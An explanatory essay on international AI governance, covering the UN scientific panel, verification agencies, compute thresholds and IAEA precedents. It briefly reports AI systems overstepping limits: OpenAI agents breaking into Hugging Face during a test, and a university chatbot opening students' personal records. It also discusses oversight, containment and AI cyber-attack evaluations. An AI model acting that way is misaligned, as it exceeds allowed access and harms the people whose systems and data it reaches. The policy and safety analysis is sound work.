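Bengio already led another international assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the EU. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first edition worked. The UK set the procedure by itself and gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control. A diverse group of experts wrote the text from published sources. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record a dissent, but could not approve or block the text. The Irish representative recorded a brief dissent, objecting that the general tone was "excessively negative".

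That report is narrower than the UN Panel's and covers only the risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio is also the first author of the 2026 edition. At a meeting about it in February 2026, he named the rapid rise of agents that can work on their own for long periods as a main change since the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

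The UN Panel relies on this report more than a casual reader would notice. It cites the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma, for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and for much of what it says about AI systems whose behaviour departs from human goals. The two reports therefore do not give governments two fully independent opinions on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

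### Should governments approve the findings?

After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could do everything people wanted from an AI assessment. To win governments over, a process would have to include many countries and cover many subjects, which would make it slow. If it relied on peer-reviewed research to be scientifically rigorous, it would miss the most recent information, which companies hold.

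They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC. Each year, independent scientists working under another organisation would write a second report covering only the risks of advanced AI. The candidates to host this second report were the network of national AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, and each had drawbacks. The two reports would share some advisers and staff but stay separate enough that governments could not slow down the scientists.

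Pouget and colleagues also warned against a third option, a purely scientific process under the UN. They thought it might dilute the material on risk, because the UN's members care about many other things, and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN later created something close to this. So far the warning looks about half right. The preliminary report covers many topics thinly, from smallholder farming to chatbots for lonely people, but the September brief was as narrow and focused on risk as the second report they wanted.

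Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to fit both aims into one body. The UN's first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, had two tiers: an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity, and an expert committee of 20. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the 40 people with a council of 40 states. The council would approve the annual report and the choice of experts, who could not have current ties to government or industry.

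The experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state that disliked a passage could record its dissent in a footnote. Morse and colleagues compare this to a state joining a treaty with a reservation about a particular paragraph. The process would be faster than the IPCC's because a single government could not hold up a sentence.

Under the two-thirds rule, if all 40 states voted, 27 could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections. The IPCC's rules, at least, do not let governments do that. The two-thirds rule would protect individual findings from a minority, but 14 states could still stop publication, because the report as a whole would also need two-thirds.

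By June 2025, a negotiating draft (United Nations, 2025) provided for a single panel of 40 people, as the final resolution does. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that, behind the scenes, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the Panel. Oweke had negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, so he is well informed but was not neutral.

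Oweke thinks a body like this needs to balance government involvement, because too much damages its scientific credibility and too little makes it easy for policymakers to ignore. The UN favoured credibility. Governments did not negotiate the preliminary report, so none is committed to it, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. A state that objected to a new safety standard could therefore reject the science behind it without contradicting anything it had agreed to.

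Requiring government approval need not have slowed the Panel, though. In the plan by Morse and colleagues, only the annual report went to the council of states for a vote. Working groups could publish special reports on urgent subjects as soon as their own members approved them, so a brief on the Hugging Face incident could have come out just as quickly. For a paired design, this looks like a better division than the UN's, because warnings have to be quick, while findings that will support binding duties need governments' backing.

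### Is it too early for a consensus?

Some critics opposed having a panel at all. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published in Forbes just after the Bletchley summit, is an early example. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, posted part of it on its website. The article repeats several criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their views. It also raises the possibility that an AI panel would end up approving models before companies could sell them.

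The worry about conformity is more serious for AI than for climate, because the science is younger. Climate scientists have had decades to find each other's mistakes. In AI, the best score on CyberGym, which tests whether systems can reproduce known security flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the preliminary report. If an official panel adopts a view of a field changing this fast, the view may soon be wrong, and researchers who doubt it may find it harder to get a hearing. A verification agency would make the problem worse, because its inspectors could enforce a mistaken finding on people who had been right to disagree.

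One reply is that a panel can agree about what is unknown. The UN Panel's members understand their mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, and the seven evidence gaps they identify do some of this. Waiting can also do harm, which is the point of the evidence dilemma. The limit of two members per nationality gives the Panel some protection against a government packing it. As for pessimism, Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation against the IPCC, that it has been too optimistic about the climate for the sake of political compromise. The two accusations could both be right, but only about different findings.

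The Panel could answer the critics better than it has. The preliminary report lacks a standard vocabulary for certainty like the IPCC's, so readers cannot easily tell well-established results from plausible ones. Its disclaimer states that not every member endorses every point, but doesn't identify the points in dispute. The Irish dissent in the other report was brief, but it made clear who disagreed and about what. The co-chairs have also spoken more boldly than the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Ressa as warning at the July launch that on the present trajectory "humanity will fail to realize the gains" that AI promises. The report doesn't go that far, and it has pages on better crop forecasts and earlier cancer detection.

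## The verification agency: standards, inspection and certification for AI

Nobody has yet built a verification agency for AI to pair with a scientific panel. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on what an independent checker would have to establish: how a developer trained a system, what the system can do, and whether anyone tested its safety properly. An agency would have to start by writing standards, because few enforceable ones exist. It would then collect declarations, check them and report its conclusions.

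### Writing the standards

A testing standard would specify which dangers developers should test for and how they should respond to the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which developers must test each new frontier model for how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before releasing the model widely.

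An international body could write some of these tests without knowing any company's secrets. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) think this is probably true of checking whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. Other standards require inside knowledge. Setting a limit on training computation, for example, depends on how efficient the latest algorithms are, and a company that had learned to train ten times more efficiently would not want a foreign regulator to know. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources, though they admit that such a recommendation would probably carry less weight.

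A containment standard would cover how developers isolate their models, especially during tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in a test, so rules about released products would not have covered them. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), who audits AI systems for a living, calls for independent audits of testing environments as well as products.

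Researchers have worked mostly on verifying training and deployment, and much less on verifying containment. The methods Baker and colleagues describe would check models, data and code, but not necessarily a company's general cybersecurity. Whistleblowers might help here, because ordinary employees know whether their company follows security rules that affect their daily work.

Incident reporting needs a standard because companies otherwise decide for themselves what to record. August describes a university chatbot meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. An audit found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not officially record it, and no rule required them to. The EU's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but only from December 2027, and near misses that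 harmed nobody would not count. August proposes a fixed legal deadline for reporting. An agency would also have to decide which near misses to include. If it asked for all of them, it might receive more reports than it could handle, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026.

### Declarations and checks

A working paper by Baker and colleagues from RAND, a US research institute, gives the most detailed account of what developers would declare and how someone could check it. The paper draws on 18 interviews with experts. Anyone with thousands of high-end AI chips would declare which clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. A training run would count as large-scale if it used thousands of these chips for several months.

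The proposal is to count computing power because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up very little physical space. A declaration of how computing power was used would include the model's weights, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. The checks would therefore have to run on secure computers that release little more than the result.

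The agency would then need to answer four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the training, or run the model, as declared?
2. Do the declared model, data and code obey the rule?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
4. Are there large data centres that nobody declared?

Suppose a developer declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and a single three-month training run. Inspectors could count the chips and use power meters to estimate roughly how much computing they had done. If the declared run accounted for only half of that, the developer would have to explain the rest. A separate computer that both sides trusted could repeat parts of the training to check that the results matched. Testing the model would make sense only after these checks, because without them the inspectors could not be sure they had the right one.

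Baker and colleagues adapted this framework from one the IAEA uses. They point out that it is about as strong as its weakest part. If three of the checks would each catch 90% of violations and the fourth only 20%, a determined cheat would take the route the fourth covers, and the agency would catch the violation about 20% of the time.

### Drawing and reporting a conclusion

No agency could be certain that a country had complied, and Baker and colleagues suggest that one might settle for 90% confidence. If the evidence was ambiguous, the agency could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, or demand more intrusive checks. It could go further by imposing a partial penalty or asking for a data centre to pause. If a party refused to cooperate, the agency could presume that it had broken the rule, as happens in nuclear inspections.

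The agency would also have to identify who was responsible for a violation. A company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have misused chips rented from a cloud provider. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice, so a provider that stayed silent would look complicit.

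It is much less clear who should receive the conclusion and what they should do with it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves for future work what powers an agency should have, how it should reach decisions and how it should respond to a breach. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate step, as it largely is for the IAEA. The three main designs for an agency divide these jobs differently between the agency and its members.

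### An inspectorate

An inspectorate would send its own staff into data centres and developers' offices, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. This arrangement would require more of states than the alternatives, because they would have to declare their large computing clusters, admit foreign inspectors at short notice and let them question employees.

The nuclear precedent for AI inspections is weaker than it looks. As Trager and colleagues note, inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. The great powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they could agree to inspections that fell mainly on those countries. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, because they have the leading developers. Each would suspect the other of using inspections to steal technology.

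A closer precedent is the Cold War arrangement in which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance directly. Baker and colleagues write that states may trust a neutral agency more, because it has less reason to steal secrets or tamper with equipment, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services. They also mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

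### Certification of whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments and leave companies to national regulators. Its auditors would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and whether it could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, similarly assesses countries on 11 outcomes.

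Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that certified countries could run. A developer would need one licence for itself and another for each model above a certain size. The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would also need a licence, and could not rent the chips to an unlicensed developer.

The penalty for lacking certification would be restricted trade. Certified countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips there. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to another. If the bans were already law, they would apply unless a government made an effort to avoid them. But if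 one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

Countries too small to regulate AI themselves could ask the organisation to monitor their firms for them. It could also help countries that failed an audit. After ICAO, the aviation body, audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train people.

Certification is attractive mainly because companies' secrets would mostly stay with the companies' own governments. It also gives an assessment panel a definite task. States must agree on minimum standards before any state can be certified, and Trager and colleagues think a body like the IPCC could inform those standards.

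The penalty looks weaker than the proposal suggests, though. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. The bans would also hurt a small country much more than a large one. Few governments seem likely to cut their companies off from American models because the United States had failed an audit.

### A coordinator for national institutes

A third kind of agency would have few or no inspectors. National AI institutes would test the models developed in their own countries, using shared methods, and the agency would compare and publish the results. The "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* comes closest, since it relies on the institutes to judge the risk. No proposal so far describes such an agency in much detail.

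A verification agency could build on some practical experience. The US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without showing each other that data. Harack believes that companies and institutes could use this approach at scale today.

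This design makes the lightest demands on states. Each would need a competent institute with access to the country's AI developers, and would have to accept results from the other institutes. It is also the easiest design to distrust, because every institute would judge its own country's companies. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company. He said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company. The certification scheme has a milder form of this problem, since the agency would at least audit the regulator.

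### What is feasible now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent review of which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think they could after the five years. The review's answer for a scheme to detect and respond to AI emergencies is "no" today and "maybe" after five years. Verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons is "very limited" now and would still be limited later.

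*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as "currently deployable". However, an inspector who walks through a data centre learns very little about what its chips are computing. Visits also take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding grade of audit, which combines short-notice visits, constant monitoring and the dismantling of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

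Baker and colleagues identify six methods that could each, in principle, answer all four questions. The table sets them beside site visits.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees know about | Usable now; nobody knows how well they would work |
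| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Usable at short notice, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Signs of any kind of breach | In use already, but other states cannot easily check it |
| Security features in chips | A record of what the chips did | Needs development, and perhaps new chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
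| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs development |

The verification methods that are ready depend mostly on people, and large AI projects involve many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that the advantage of having so many people involved could shrink as AI does more of the work of building AI.

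An AI inspectorate that inspected only the largest data centres would presumably have far fewer sites to visit than the IAEA, which covers about 1,300 facilities. Each inspection would be harder, though, because AI inspectors have no measurement equivalent to weighing uranium.

Several technical projects aim to fill that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of a data centre's activity at its link to the outside world, which would avoid having to monitor each chip. Someone would still have to check that evidence against the developer's declaration.

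The demonstration with Anthropic used confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets a program work on data without exposing it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets because the United States or China might be able to break it. For those, he suggests having a developer's hardware produce a cryptographic fingerprint of its data during training. The developer would later bring the data to a neutral data centre overseen by both sides, where the fingerprint would show whether it was the same data. Only the test results would leave the data centre.

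According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large undeclared data centre, but it is unclear whether they would work for a facility the size of a single rack. This uncertainty matters more each year as training becomes more efficient.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for verifying limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher expects that others might turn out to be undesirable. This is a fairly frank admission, since Scher was also the first author of the treaty draft that would restrict AI research.

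An agency founded in 2026 could visit declared sites, protect whistleblowers, and test models that developers handed over. It could also certify governments, since its auditors would mainly read laws and question regulators. Those regulators would face the same technical problems as the agency in their own countries, and neither they nor the agency could yet show that a large developer had declared everything it trained.

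How soon this changes depends partly on funding. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one kind of monitoring hardware, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training frontier models. Governments need not wait for a treaty, because many of the same methods would help them enforce their own laws, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

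### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

Many people doubt that an IAEA for AI could work. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a Russian news report from 5 October, quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, who considers such an agency unlikely. He cites the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users, and the speed at which AI spreads into other systems, often with both civilian and military uses.

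The simplest objection, raised by Bremmer and Suleyman, is that software is easy to copy. The best reply is that inspectors should focus on the chips used for training, so that they find a dangerous model before its developer releases it. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries dominate both the chip supply chain and cloud computing.

That reply holds only for a limited time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Baker and colleagues accept that no agency could permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They think verification should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This aim is more modest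 than the IAEA's, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra time.

Harack and colleagues also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still conclude that states could verify rules on such training within a few years. If they are right, spreading out the chips would make an agency's job larger and more expensive, but not impossible.

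AI also has civilian uses everywhere and billions of users. No agency could inspect all of these uses, but no serious proposal calls for that. Baker and colleagues leave out anything smaller than thousands of chips working for months, which excludes home computers and most businesses. Kozyulin's strongest claim, that verification is technically "practically impossible", was about a comprehensive ban, and a rule for a few dozen very large data centres is much easier to check. Small-scale use of a powerful model would still go unchecked, and Baker and colleagues concede that it might be dangerous too. On military uses, Harack and colleagues come close to agreeing with Kozyulin.

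Another problem is that private firms hold AI technology, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer certification to an inspectorate, because a treaty can bind governments and governments can license firms, roughly as they do in aviation. This is a good answer for countries willing to regulate their developers, but it doesn't help with countries that are unwilling.

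Finally, the IAEA has often struggled. Iraq had secret nuclear sites that were discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2011 the agency concluded that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed four years earlier, was very likely an undeclared reactor. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. In Iran, IAEA inspectors found the evidence themselves but later lost most of their access.

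Some of these failures have remedies. After Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from governments while keeping its own ability to judge whether it was true. An AI agency could do this from the start. Losing access is harder to fix. Trager and colleagues regard referral to the Security Council as too politicised and too slow for AI, and prefer trade restrictions that each country applies on its own. These might be effective because the chip industry is concentrated, so the supplying countries could stop selling to a state that expelled inspectors. That threat would work on a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would do little to the United States, where Nvidia is based, and perhaps less each year to China, where Huawei designs its own.

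## From a scientific finding to an inspection

An assessment panel might report that some AI models can break into company networks without human help. Before inspectors could act on this finding, someone would have to choose a threshold, the level of ability at which rules apply, and someone would have to write a standard for what developers must do at that level. Inspectors would then check whether a developer had met the standard, and if it had not, someone would decide how to respond.

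| Step | Who decides | Document that results | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Scientists on the panel | Annual report or brief | It is too vague to measure, or out of date |
| Threshold | States, on scientists' advice | Treaty annex or council decision | It uses the wrong quantity, or nobody revises it |
| Standard | The agency's technical staff, with its board's approval | Test procedure and list of duties | A dangerous model can pass the test |
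| Check | Inspectors or a national AI institute | Report on one developer or state | Inspectors lack access, or run too few tests |
| Response | The agency's board or its member states | Resolution, order or trade restriction | States delay it, or the offender ignores it |

Scientists can describe what a model at each level of ability could do, but states should set the thresholds, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule, in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. States would have to choose both the quantity and the value. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation, a former US executive order used 10<sup>26</sup>, and a vetoed California bill used a training cost of $100 million.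 All three thresholds are based on what goes into a model. A capability threshold, based on what the model can do, would be closer to the panel's concerns but harder to determine precisely.

The standard attaches duties to the threshold. It might require a developer to isolate any model that completes a specified simulated attack in half its attempts, and to notify the agency before releasing it. Even a good standard can't be applied until someone can test models against it. The EU was due to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reported in July that a planned EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity would not be ready until 2027. A response can also come long after a check. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council on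 that finding until September 2026.

### How 8 kilograms became an inspection goal

The IAEA has been through these steps for nuclear material. Its 1972 model agreement for states without nuclear weapons made the aim of safeguards the "timely detection" of missing "significant quantities" of material, but defined neither phrase. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts spent several years defining them. In 1977 the group proposed numbers for how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should notice the loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The experts called these provisional guidelines, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

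The table lists quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary and timeliness goals from NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020). Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built the factories and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
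|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

An inspection goal has a quantity part and a time part. At a store of separated plutonium, inspectors must measure enough over each accounting period to conclude that 8 kg has not gone missing bit by bit. They must also visit often enough to notice within about a month if someone removed 8 kg at once. The conclusion that governments receive uses the expert group's unit, the significant quantity. Tempus reported in *Progress in safeguards* that the Director General told the Board in June 1984 that inspectors had found no anomaly in 1983 that would indicate the diversion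 of a significant quantity.

NTI explains that the agreements do not require the agency to show that missing material went into a bomb, which would usually be impossible. If the agency cannot verify that nothing was diverted, the Board may report the state to the Security Council.

The numbers have had critics for decades. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Cochran was also puzzled that inspectors have a month to notice missing plutonium metal when a state could shape it into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He thought a month was too short for diplomacy as well, so even a warning on time might come too late. The early numbers also did not always have much scientific basis. Before one round of talks in Europe,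 the United States proposed its own safeguards criteria, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded that no formal study supported them.

The provisional figures have nevertheless lasted almost half a century. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) attributes this largely to money. Cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of funds, so any change becomes a political fight. An AI agency should expect similar fights once its budget and its members' costs depend on a threshold. It would also have to deal with a changing technology, whereas plutonium still behaves as it did in 1977.

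At some plants, the measurement error is also larger than one significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel, and its measured inputs and outputs never match exactly. Cochran estimates that a plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year would have an unexplained difference of half to one significant quantity, and some commercial plants are ten times larger. Inspectors there cannot rely on accounting alone to detect the loss of 8 kg in a year. The same problem arises with AI.

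### Three runs in ten, or six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

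Suppose a standard applied to any model that succeeds in at least half its runs. It is tempting to conclude that the April version was under the threshold and the May version over it. But ten runs are a small sample of what a model would do in thousands. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

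(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 this gives about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 about 31% to 83%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result settles whether the model had crossed the threshold. The runs do not even establish that the newer version was better at this attack. If the two were equally good, a random split of their nine successes would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time. (AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the newer version also completed a second simulation that had defeated the older one.)

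An agency would need a decision rule, and reasonable rules give different answers here. If five successes in ten count as crossing the threshold, the April version is cleared and the May version is caught. This rule would wrongly catch a model with a true success rate of 30% about 15% of the time, and miss one with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. A rule that favours developers might catch a model only if the whole interval lies above half, which takes at least nine successes in ten, so neither version would be caught. A cautious rule might clear a model only if the whole interval lies below half, which takes at most one success, so both would be caught.

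More runs would help, but an inspector would need about 200 to have a four-in-five chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 60% is above half. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so 200 runs could use 20 billion. An agency might decide to accept a higher chance of error, as nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA's glossary gives an example of a fuel check with a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. But the agency would have to state its rule before the tests, because afterwards everyone would know which rule suited them.

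What the inspector counts matters just as much. The April version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the threshold had been half the steps instead of half the runs, both would have reached it. The token budget and the test environment matter too. The April version was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the model. So a usable standard has to state the test, the token budget, what counts as success, the number of runs and the decision rule. It also has to state when a developer must test again because, as AISI points out, capabilities can jump without a new release.

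Tests also become too easy as models improve. On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, the newest models succeeded almost every time, even on the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer estimate the models' limits precisely. It is now building harder tests.

### How fast a threshold ages

Compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a threshold *T* has to fall to *T*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years to cover models of the same capability. The table starts from a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and shows how low it would need to be by the time states act on different kinds of advice.

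| Time until states revise the threshold | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a quick brief) | 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 year (an annual report) | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 years (an annual report, then a year of negotiation) | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 years (a cycle as long as the IPCC's) | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

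A panel that reported every six years would leave the threshold hundreds or even tens of thousands of times too high by the next report. With *g* at 6, the right figure would by then be below 10<sup>22</sup>, the level under which even the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves training unregulated. An annual report would keep the threshold much closer to the right figure, if states acted on it promptly. Briefs like the UN Panel's can come out faster, but the right figure changes by less than a factor of two in three months, so they are more useful for sudden events than for routine updates. A long cycle might still suit slower questions, such as whether training computation is the right thing to measure.

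The weak point in this arithmetic is *g*. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which looked mainly at pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. (This is Anson Ho, not the Lewis Ho who led the 2023 survey of institutions.) They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, *C*, and assumed that

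*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the training computation and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used one training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability within it should come from computation alone. The average *k* was 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

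The three Llama families gave quite different values of *k*, and the full range for *g* runs from 1 to 50. If *g* were 1, the threshold would never need to change, but if it were 50, the threshold would have to fall to 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> after one year. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate of *g* rose to 9.

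*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives higher estimates still. It looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far, and estimates that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. But its forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In an online exchange, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Epoch paper, was sceptical of some of this but accepted that 3 is too low for catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is probably the better guide for inspectors, who need to know how little computation a latecomer would need to reach a given capability.

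Because the range is so wide, states could not simply write a value of *g* into a treaty and let the threshold fall every year. They could start with a modest yearly cut and ask the panel to correct it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the power to revise thresholds quickly. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because they cannot cover every risk, but suggests using them to adjust the compute threshold. If a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations matched last year's models trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold would fall tenfold.

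A lower threshold also means more work for inspectors. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible. Perhaps for this reason, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold over time so that it only ever affects a few frontier systems.

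Lowering the threshold keeps a particular dangerous ability subject to inspection even as it takes fewer resources to develop. Raising it keeps inspectors focused on the most capable models, where new abilities appear first, but lets older abilities spread unchecked. Scientists can estimate how far the threshold should move under either proposal, but only states can decide which proposal they want. The UN Panel could publish both estimates under its "non-prescriptive" mandate.

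Training computation is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and the computation used when a model runs have both grown in importance. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow subject, can also change a model's abilities, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* it typically needs less than 1% of the computation of pre-training. An agency could also watch for heavy use of models, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this signal will fade in the same way, because running a capable model also takes less computation over time. It may therefore make most sense to use a compute threshold to decide whom inspectors visit, and a capability test to decide what the developer must do next.

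### What a finding sets off

In the simplest arrangement, the panel only advises, as the UN Panel does now. Scientists can publish an uncertain warning without worrying that it will shut down somebody's data centre, and a mistake does little harm. But governments can ignore the panel without having to admit it. Requiring the agency to answer each finding in writing, within perhaps 60 days, would at least put any refusal to act on record.

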